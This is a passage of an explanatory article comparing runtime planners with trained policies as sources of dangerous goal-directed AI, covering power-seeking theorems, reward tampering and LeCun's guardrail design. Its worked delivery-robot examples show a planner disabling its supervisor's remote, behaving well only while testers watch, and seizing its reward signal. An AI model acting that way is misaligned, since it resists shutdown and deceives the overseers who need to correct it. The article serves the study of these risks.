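# Runtime planning with world models and trained policies: which is more likely to produce dangerous goal-directed AI

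## Two ways for a machine to choose what to do

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model that operates a web browser for someone. Engineers can make it choose in two basic ways. The system can work out each decision as it runs, by predicting where the available actions would lead and taking the one with the best predicted result. Or engineers can do the optimising beforehand, by training a function that turns observations directly into actions, which the system then runs. AI safety researchers disagree about which is more likely to produce a machine that pursues far-reaching goals against human wishes. Some expect machines that plan to be the more dangerous kind, while others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, want to build them because designers could write safety constraints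 into them.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard symbols: *s* for a state of the environment, *a* for an action, *r* for a reward and π for a policy. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time. Rewards may come late. For example, a chess program typically receives nothing for forty moves and then a single +1, 0 or −1 when the game ends.

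A world model predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. Programmers can write one by hand, as they do with the rules of chess, or the system can learn one from experience. An objective is the function a planner uses to score the outcomes it predicts, and engineers who prefer to minimise it call it a cost. Objectives are easy to confuse with rewards because designers often use the same quantity for both, but a reward shapes the policy during training, while a planner uses its objective every time it acts.

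### The planner and the policy

A runtime planner is a system that, for each decision, searches over possible actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome scores best. In symbols, it looks for the sequence of actions

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} R(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat s_t = f(\hat s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad \hat s_0 = s.$$

Here *s* is the present state, *f* the world model and *R* the objective. *H* is the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the hats mark predicted states. The planner usually carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state and plans again, which control engineers call model-predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors, which otherwise compound with each predicted step.

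The formula is short, but applying it can take an enormous amount of computation. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 sequences of four moves and about 590 trillion sequences of ten. No strong planner searches them all, and most of the skill in designing one is in deciding which sequences to skip.

An amortised policy is a trained function that maps observations straight to actions. Its designers pick a network π with adjustable parameters φ and fit these over a training set of *N* situations *x* with good actions *y*:

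$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \text{then act by} \quad a = \pi_{\phi^*}(x).$$

The loss 𝓛 measures how far the network's answer is from the good action. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the good actions, so training makes an action more probable when it has led to more reward than expected. Either way, the minimisation over φ finishes before the system meets the situation it must act in. At runtime the system needs only one pass through the network, which takes little compute.

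Beren Millidge calls the planner a direct optimiser and the policy an amortised one in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 post he wrote as part of his work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The term "amortised" comes from Bayesian statistics. A statistician often wants to infer a hidden quantity θ from a data point *x*, but the exact answer, the posterior distribution *p*(θ|*x*), tends to be too hard to compute. One remedy is to search a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior, starting again for every new *x*. Amortised inference instead trains a network on many data points and their solutions, so that it learns to map a new *x* to an approximate answer. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use, as an accountant spreads the price of a machine over the years it runs.

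Millidge's own formulas cover this statistical case. A commenter under the post found minor errors in them and offered simpler ones, in which the direct system returns whichever output minimises a loss, and the amortised system returns the output of a function whose parameters minimised the average loss over a dataset. Another commenter gave an example from language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. They can draw many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, which is a search at runtime. Or they can train the language model against those scores until its first answer tends to score well. Both methods have the same objective but use the computing power at different times.

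Millidge argues that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the optimal solution to the problem. An amortised optimiser would instead arrive at the Bayes-optimal posterior over solutions given its training data, meaning the best possible account of what solutions in that data look like. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. No such book exists in the training text, so a perfect model of that text would return what people today would write if they were guessing.

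The claim needs qualifying for both planners and policies. A planner optimises the objective as written, using the world model it has, and no amount of computing power corrects errors in either. For policies, a commenter objected that in reinforcement learning extra computing power would mostly go into gathering more experience. An agent with unlimited experience would eventually have in its dataset whatever a direct optimiser could have found, unless its way of exploring kept it from getting there. This objection is strong for agents that generate their own data, but much weaker for systems that imitate a fixed dataset.

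The line between the two kinds is not sharp. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a restatement from April 2023, treats them as two ends of a spectrum. One reader pointed out that a language model set to produce its most likely next word also takes a maximum, and asked what the difference was. The best answer is probably that the model takes this maximum over its own output probabilities. This step doesn't involve predicted states of the world or a separate function that scores them.

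### A robot and a closed corridor

A small example shows where the two methods behave differently. A delivery robot gets 10 points for bringing a parcel to an office. It can take a short corridor, which loses it 1 point for time and battery use, or a long one, which loses it 3. On an ordinary day the short route therefore scores 9 and the long route 7, so a planner and a well-trained policy both take the short one.

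Today someone has closed the short corridor. A planner whose world model includes the closure predicts that a robot taking the short route will lose 1 and deliver nothing, for a total of −1. The long corridor's total is 7, so the planner chooses it, although it may never have encountered a closed corridor before.

A policy might instead have learned from 1,000 runs, all with the short corridor open. Heading for that corridor worked every time, and nothing in training linked barriers to the choice of route, so the robot may still head for it even if its camera shows the barrier. It may also do better, because networks sometimes generalise well from other things they have learned. If the engineers had closed the corridor in, say, a tenth of the training runs, the policy would very likely have learned to take the long way round when there is a barrier, and in that building it would behave exactly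 like the planner without making any predictions.

The planner's success also depends on having an accurate map. If the map still shows the corridor as open, the planner computes 9 against 7 and drives up to the barrier, just as the policy does. With a correct map, it can do something it has never done before as soon as it calculates that this is better. This ability lets it deliver the parcel, and it is also why Millidge thinks planners are riskier.

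### Search that trains the policy, policy that guides the search

Most strong systems combine the two. The standard example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes in a position and outputs a probability **p** for every move and an estimate *v* of the expected result. By itself, that network is an amortised policy. AlphaZero adds a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out imagined continuations from the current position. At each branch, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network assigns a high probability, and that have led to positions with high estimated value. After many continuations, the program converts the number of times the search visited each move into a new set of probabilities,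 **π**, and chooses its move from these.

The search then becomes the source of the policy's training data. When a game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term amortises the search by pulling the network's proposals **p** towards the search's probabilities **π**. The next search starts from better proposals and reaches better conclusions, which the network then trains on. The learned policy let AlphaZero search far fewer positions than Stockfish, then a champion chess program. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games.

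AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, which served as a perfect world model, while its successor MuZero had to learn a model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three learned functions. The first encodes past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. The tree search runs entirely on these hidden states. Training requires the predicted rewards, values and policies to be accurate, but the hidden states don't have to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and it set new records for both mean and median score on 57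 Atari video games.

The benefit of search at runtime varied between games. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as a perfect one, even with ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times what it had used in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The policy already played well with almost no search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

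*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), examines how planning contributes to MuZero's performance. It distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses a model to select actions, from background planning, which uses a model to improve a policy. The team compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100. A version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Using deep search only to compute the training targets raised the median to 68.5, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. The team concludes that planning is most useful in the learning process. An agent can therefore owe much of its skill to search during training, even if it does no search when it acts.

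Planning can also depend on a trained policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared MuZero's search with and without the policy's proposals. In all but one environment, removing the proposals hurt search with the learned model more than search with a perfect simulator. Part of MuZero's apparent planning ability therefore comes from its policy.

### Chess without search

Chess provides the most direct test of how much planning can be trained into a policy. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. The researchers then trained transformers, the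 type of network behind today's language models, with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It compares moves by score, as a planner does, but doesn't predict future positions.

In fast games against people on Lichess, this program earned an Elo rating of 2895, which its makers call grandmaster level. (A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91 per cent.) It could not have done this by memorizing positions, since nearly every game soon reaches one that is not in the training set. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. The paper gives possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups of players seldom meet, and programs may be better at exploiting the network's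 occasional tactical mistakes.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, each played with and without search.

| System | Network alone, choosing by policy | Network alone, choosing by value | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

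Each program gains over 400 points from search, even compared with the stronger of its two search-free versions. The transformer scores below its teacher by a similar margin. The systems differ in training and in the information they receive, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons between columns.

The transformer sometimes failed to win positions that were completely won. In such positions, many moves get a predicted chance of winning of nearly 100 per cent, and the network has no record of which winning line it began a move earlier, so it would switch between lines. The remedy was to let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all had predicted chances above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. The published rating therefore depends partly on search, which was used where a player has to hold to one plan over several moves.

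Search-free play has since improved. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report ratings of 2374 with a single pass per move and 2466 with a pass for each legal move, on a scale that puts the 2024 transformer at 2299. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) decline to use the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournament chess. They also argue that copying a search is an imperfect way to learn to play without one, because the moves a search favours are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who cannot search afterwards, and because a weaker player reaches positions that never arose in the search's own games.

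Chess programs still benefit from search. When Monroe and colleagues put their network inside Leela Chess Zero, with tree search switched on, it added over 100 points, and the combination beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The two highest ratings quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), from an April 2026 list, are 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, and both programs search. But search takes time. According to *CHSM8* (2026), a smaller model called ChessLFM gains about 310 points from its own search but takes some 30 times as long over each move. Even so, three other models that do not search did as well or better. At least in chess, better training can provide some of the benefit of search, and there are signs that some of these networks have learned to look ahead within a single pass.

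### A model, a search and a goal

Two more terms are central to the safety debate. Consequentialist planning means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes. A runtime planner does this by design. A policy may do it if training has produced a planning process inside the network, or it may just respond in ways that worked before. A broadly scoped goal depends on outcomes over long periods, in many domains or across large parts of the world. Winning a chess game is a narrow goal, since it concerns only one board for an hour or so. Raising a company's profits over the next twenty years is a broad goal, because laws, rivals, employees and public opinion all affect it.

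In the planner's formula, the breadth of the goal depends on what the objective *R* counts and how far ahead the horizon *H* extends. A robot that plans five minutes ahead and scores only deliveries doesn't choose actions for their effects next week. But a planner with a learned value estimate can choose actions for the sake of outcomes much later than any it explicitly predicts. AlphaZero's search, for example, stops well before the end of the game, and its network estimates the final result from the positions where the search stops.

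Having a world model, searching with it and having a far-reaching goal are separate properties, though people often conflate them. A network that predicts the next frames of a driving video from steering commands has a world model but doesn't choose actions. An agent trained by background planning may not use its world model once deployed. AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions a second, but its objective covers only the result of the game.

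A system could also serve a far-reaching goal without searching. For example, a policy could imitate the decisions of a planner with a broad objective, much as the chess transformer imitates Stockfish. In familiar situations, it would steer events toward the same outcomes as the planner. In unfamiliar ones, it might continue to do so or do something pointless, depending on how the network generalised. It is doubtful that such a policy could defeat determined human opposition without working anything out as it went. Much of the dispute over which kind of machine is more dangerous is about how readily a system with one of these properties acquires the others.

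## The case that runtime planners are the greater danger

### Behaviour without precedent

A planner can act in ways it never has before, as when a delivery robot takes a new route. Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that this ability has no natural limit, so with enough computing power a planner's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily from its previous behaviour. Its choice depends on the objective, the world model and the depth of the search, not on its past behaviour. An engineer who has watched a planner for a year knows which actions scored best in that year's situations, at the search depth the hardware then allowed. Faster hardware may let the planner find a better-scoring sequence of actions that nobody has seen.

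A trained policy stays closer to its training data than a runtime planner does. Millidge thinks current neural networks almost certainly cannot generalise accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training. Extra computing power improves the network's model of the solutions in the data, so if those solutions include few dangerous actions, a more capable network should be safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralisation, where the network gives a harmful action more probability than the data support. Millidge expects diminishing returns, as in today's generative models. Sudden jumps in ability would then be unlikely, and developers could, at least in theory, estimate before deployment how a policy will behave in new situations.

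The argument is more convincing about a policy's skill than about its safety. A policy far outside its training data is unlikely to carry out a clever new plan, but its mistakes can still do damage. The premise about the data also fails for agents that generate their own training data, because harmful actions that earn reward will end up in that data. Millidge also acknowledges that training might build a planner inside a policy, which would lead people to overestimate the policy's safety.

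### Two explanations for an impressive feat

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the Astera Institute. In his February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he asks the reader to imagine an AI that can, without help, found and run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so there must be some explanation for how the AI finds actions that do. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

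An AI can choose its actions by consequentialism or by imitation. A consequentialist AI has something that amounts to desires about the future, and it searches for actions that will fulfil them. For imitation, developers train the AI to predict what a skilled human would do in many situations, and it then does what it predicts.

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that is useful, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this of consequentialist systems by default, because a search for the highest score will use any means available and give no weight to whatever the objective omits. An objective that rewards human happiness may favour drugging people by force, and one that penalises lying may only teach the AI not to get caught. Byrnes's longer post *Foom & Doom 2* gives a harmless example from an older game-playing program, which paused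 Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Training an AI to imitate people doesn't make it ruthless by default, since most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, though other researchers dispute this. But he thinks imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what humans have already worked out. Either language models stay within that limit and another kind of AI overtakes them, or developers find a way to make them choose actions by their expected consequences. He predicts that the resulting AI will be ruthless in both cases.

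In the comments, Byrnes defends this with a thought experiment. Someone seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checks whether they have invented new sciences, as humanity did. To build on their own discoveries, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that errors would pile up unless the models judged ideas by their results in the world, which amounts to having an objective. Over time, the new material would dilute what the models had absorbed from human text.

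One reader asked how anyone could know there are only two explanations. The reply was that no third method has worked after decades of thought. That is a reason to take the list seriously, but it doesn't prove the list is complete. Another reader thought the two could mix. A model that had learned a decent character by imitation might judge new ideas by its existing values, while developers kept training that character. Byrnes doubts the character would survive unlimited learning, but he is guessing about training methods that nobody has built.

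Byrnes points out that consequentialism need not lead to ruthlessness, and gives humans as the example. He believes that the brain runs on reinforcement learning and planning, and that evolution restrained most people by giving them social instincts. Nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine, which is the problem he works on. In an interview in early 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes he had become slightly less worried because coding agents finish a task and wait for the next command. Byrnes answered that he fears a different kind of AI, and he put the probability of doom at 90 per cent. Friendly behaviour from today's models is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, but he concedes that he has no direct evidence for it either.

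Byrnes and Millidge also disagree about which systems are dangerous. Byrnes counts both planners and agents trained by reinforcement learning as dangerous. His argument gives a reason to fear a planner more than a policy that copies people, but not more than a policy trained on rewards. The delivery robot makes that second comparison easier.

### The robot and the remote control

Suppose a supervisor has a remote control and halts the robot in 20 per cent of its runs. A halted robot delivers nothing and still loses the point for using the corridor. The short corridor is then worth

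$$0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7,$$

and the long one 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. The robot could also switch off its radio receiver before it sets out, which costs 1 more point in time and makes the remote useless. That plan is worth

$$10 - 1 - 1 = 8.$$

So the planner disables the remote, even if no training run included that action. It only needs a world model that predicts what happens when the receiver is off, and a search that includes switching it off as a possible action. The objective covers only parcels, time and battery use, and doesn't include escaping control.

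In general, let *p* be the probability that someone stops the machine, *V* the value it loses if they do, and *c* the cost of preventing this. Prevention raises the planner's score whenever

$$pV > c.$$

Here *pV* is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the 1 lost by switching off the receiver. If the supervisor halted only 5 per cent of runs, *pV* would be 0.5 and the planner would leave the receiver on. A robot that tolerates light supervision may therefore begin to evade it when the supervisor becomes stricter, or when the robot uses a better world model to find a way of evading supervision that loses less.

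The robot is indifferent to its remote only when the two sides are exactly equal. Similarly, Thornley (2025) cites two theorems on which agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down, under conditions that look innocuous. If an agent under those conditions has no preference between a short life and a long one, making the long one any better or the short one any worse makes it prefer the long one.

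A longer horizon increases the value at stake. Suppose the receiver stays off once the robot has disabled it, and each halt cancels only the delivery in progress. Halts then reduce the robot's score by an average of 2 points per delivery, while disabling the receiver reduces it only once. The table compares an easy method of disabling it, which takes off 1 point, with a laborious one that takes off 15.

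| Deliveries within the horizon | Average loss from halts | Disables the remote at a cost of 1? | Disables it at a cost of 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| 5 | 10 | yes | no |
| 8 | 16 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 200 | yes | yes |

The incentive to disable the remote is even stronger if a halt ends the robot's service for good. The robot's expected total over eight deliveries is then 72 points without interference and about 29 with the remote working, so the planner would disable the remote even if doing so lost it up to about 43 points.

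A broader objective can have the same effect. If the planner's objective includes the deliveries of fifty robots, and one switch stops them all, *V* is fifty times as large. But a broader objective can also make a planner accept control. Suppose the supervisor halts the robot only when it is about to hit someone it hasn't noticed, and the objective counts a collision as −50. Disabling the remote would then reduce the expected score from 7 to −2, so the planner would leave the remote alone. The planner has an incentive to resist when its objective omits what the supervisor is trying to protect.

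A policy trained by reinforcement learning can acquire the same behaviour only if the supervisor halts some runs during training and the policy at some point tries switching off the receiver, by chance or because something similar worked elsewhere. Each run in which it does so scores 8 against an average of 7, so training makes the act more probable. If the policy never tries it in 1,000 runs, training never reinforces it, and the robot will most likely keep responding to the remote.

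The result also depends on how the engineers treat halted runs. If they discard every halted run, the short corridor averages 9 points in the remaining runs while the run with the receiver off still scores 8, so training discourages turning the receiver off. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes research on agents whose actions someone else can override. The agents' response depends on the training objective, and some standard agents ignore the possibility of an override.

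The planner can work out the act the first time it is worthwhile, whereas the policy usually has to come across it in training. This makes policies safer, but less so as training grows longer and more varied, because an agent with millions of runs in a rich environment will try most of the easy tricks available.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The robot's calculation concerns one objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what holds for most objectives. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another (sometimes by chance) and a reward for each state. They define the power of a state *s* as

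$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

*V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards under the reward function *R*, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The average runs over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front stops the result growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore the ability to do well at many different goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is permanently off has a power of ½, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws.

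The central theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another under some relabelling of states, then, given certain conditions, at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in either of two places where it keeps running, and someone assigns the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and staying on is better in the other four. With 999 places to keep running, being off would get the highest reward in only one assignment in a thousand.

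Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it optimal not to die at once. "Most" here refers to a count of reshuffled rewards, few of which resemble the game's real scoring.

The proof covers optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and the shutdown result applies to agents that don't discount the future. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one.

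The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states at all. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states reveals little about what a real agent would do.

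Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling values reveals much about a particular agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having the two numbers reversed. And an agent may avoid shutdown, or seek power in the theorem's sense, without coming anywhere near permanently disempowering humanity.

These objections are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They weaken the robot's calculation less, because it starts from a given objective and doesn't need to count any others. It depends instead on whether designers would leave so much out of the objective. Thorstad thinks advanced systems would understand human values too well for that. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research.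 It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But GPT-4o is a policy trained largely on human text, the kind of system Byrnes too expects to behave decently, so its answer is little evidence of how a planner with a programmed objective would behave.

The theorem concerns optimal behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. It applies more directly to planners with accurate world models, since extra computing power brings them closer to the optimum. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner tries to extend the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists two further extensions. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency holds for a broad class of decision-makers that need not be optimal, provided someone can redirect them from one goal to another. Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent that has learned a goal compatible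 with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

But Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, as *The Veto Variable* also notes. Millidge similarly describes them as repeating and generalising behaviour that earned reward. If they are right, the reward function alone is a poor guide to what a policy will do about its off switch.

### Agents that plan far ahead

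An agent may also have to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent in this position faces an ambiguity that no data can resolve. Suppose the robot's 10 points arrive when an office worker sends a signal by pressing a button marked "received". The goal could be to deliver parcels or to make the signal arrive, and during training the two always go together. If the robot sends the signal itself, the points still arrive, which fits the second account. No observation can refute that account, and an agent that acts on it will do best by taking control of the signal and keeping people away from it. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently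 advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent forms hypotheses about its goal and that it plans in an environment it doesn't fully know. A policy that merely repeats rewarded behaviour forms no such hypotheses. A planner with a hand-written objective also avoids this ambiguity about its goal, though the objective may be wrong.

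*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (Science, 2024), extends the warning to long-term planning agents in general. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper that takes up their case, describes these as agents that can plan over extended periods far more effectively than humans. Cohen and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that all such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. The robot's table suggests why they focus on long-term planning, since an agent that plans further ahead stands to lose more when someone stops it. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources for building them.

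They favour a ban because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the dilemma of how to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so. Suppose testers remove any robot that touches its receiver. Touching the receiver is then worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth 7, so a planner that can predict the testers' response leaves it alone. Once the testers have gone, touching the receiver is worth 8. The robot passes the test and later disables the remote, although its objective never changed.

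Long-term planning agents and runtime planners are slightly different categories. The first excludes a planner that looks only five minutes ahead but might include a policy that had learned to pursue distant goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* adds that an AI system might work out a plan and then retrain a faster component to do similar tasks without planning, much as AlphaZero's search trains its policy. A rule that covered only systems that search at runtime would miss such a component.

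### Chess engines and small goals

Some runtime planners, such as chess engines, are harmless even though they plan extensively. Byrnes agrees, and says he is happy for ruthless consequentialist AIs to play chess or design chips. A chess engine's world model contains only the board, and its only actions are legal moves. Searching deeper would not produce a plan to bribe the arbiter, because no sequence of moves in the model does that. The model also doesn't include anyone who might switch the computer off, so *p* is zero for the engine.

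The worry is therefore about planners whose world models include people, money and computers, not about strong planning alone. Byrnes expects developers to keep working towards such planners because the market for AI that can build new industries would be enormous. They may find it difficult, because most of the world outside games involves very many possible actions, a lot of chance or much hidden information. Millidge observed in 2022 that planning struggles in these conditions, though it does well in narrow domains such as board games.

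Designers could also keep a planner's objective narrow and its horizon short. This would help, since a robot that looks one delivery ahead will not give up 15 points to disable its remote. But it wouldn't remove the incentive, because the robot in the first calculation disabled its remote for the sake of a single parcel. A short-sighted planner wouldn't spend months preparing to evade its supervisors, but it might evade them if doing so brought an immediate reward. And if it uses a learned value estimate, as AlphaZero does, distant outcomes can still influence its choices. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss a short horizon, which they call myopia, as one of several remedies, alongside imitation learning, and have concerns about all of them.

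Restricting the planning horizon also makes the machine less useful. A company that wants a machine to run a factory for a year would get little use from one that plans only five minutes ahead. Managers could do the long-term planning themselves, dividing the year's work into small jobs and checking each result, but that takes time and money, and competitors who skip the checks will work faster. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that an AI which makes long-term plans and finds ways around obstacles almost has to contain some fairly strong optimisation towards particular states of the world.

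Thornley's proposal changes the agent's preferences rather than its horizon. The agent would have preferences only between futures of the same length, so it would still try to do its work well. Given some further conditions, it would never give up anything to change the probability of an early shutdown. A robot with such preferences wouldn't give up even 1 point to disable its remote, however many deliveries lay ahead. A policy would have to acquire these preferences through training, whereas a planner's designers could try to write them into its objective.

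## The case that runtime planners are the safer design

The delivery robot could disable its remote because it could predict what would happen afterwards. Yann LeCun wants machines to have this kind of foresight for safety, since a machine that predicts the results of an action can reject it before acting. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost no AI agents today can predict the outcomes of their actions. He called acting without such predictions a very bad way to produce an action and said that "it might be dangerous".

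LeCun is a professor at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that he describes as a vision and not a technical work. In one of his examples, a self-driving car that learns by reinforcement may need thousands of trials to find out that taking a bend too fast can make it skid, while a person who knows a little about how objects move can foresee this. A planner with a good world model can likewise avoid an accident it has never had, whereas a policy has to learn about many accidents by having them, at best in a simulator.

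### The parts of the machine

LeCun divides the machine into modules. The perception module turns camera images and other sensor data into an estimate of the present state. The world model makes predictions and fills in what the sensors miss. LeCun wants it to leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. He calls this kind of model a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The hierarchical version, H-JEPA, makes long-range predictions in broad terms and short-range ones in detail. An actor module proposes and improves actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs.

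The cost module gives each state *s* a single number, which the machine tries to keep low:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The functions *IC*ᵢ are intrinsic costs, which engineers write and training never changes. LeCun suggests costs that act like pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity, and others that make human company pleasant and human suffering unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also mentions a cost for violating hard-coded constraints on behaviour, which is the closest of these to a guardrail. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

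The functions *TC*ⱼ make up the critic, a network that estimates the intrinsic costs still to come. To train it, the machine takes a state from memory at time τ, looks up the intrinsic cost a while later, at τ + δ, and adjusts the critic to reduce

$$\big(IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\big)^2.$$

The memory also holds states the machine has only simulated while planning. A wheeled robot's critic could therefore learn to rate the top of a staircase as dangerous without the robot ever falling down one.

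Finally, the configurator prepares the other modules for each task, partly by setting the weights *u* and *v*. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. It also matters for safety. A fixed cost has little effect if the configurator can turn its weight down, so LeCun recommends only simple adjustments to the intrinsic costs.

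### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose the robot is at a junction with a parcel. The configurator has set up the modules for a delivery, and perception estimates the current state, *s*₀. The actor proposes driving down the short corridor at full speed, and the world model predicts the states *s*₁ to *s*_T that would follow.

The cost module then scores the prediction. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun separates the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, from guardrail costs, which apply to every predicted state along the way. The total is

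$$F(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k G_k(s_t),$$

where each *G*ₖ is one guardrail. If full speed would take the robot within a few centimetres of someone halfway down the corridor, the final state still looks perfect, because the parcel arrives. But the guardrail raises the cost of the state halfway along, so the plan as a whole scores badly.

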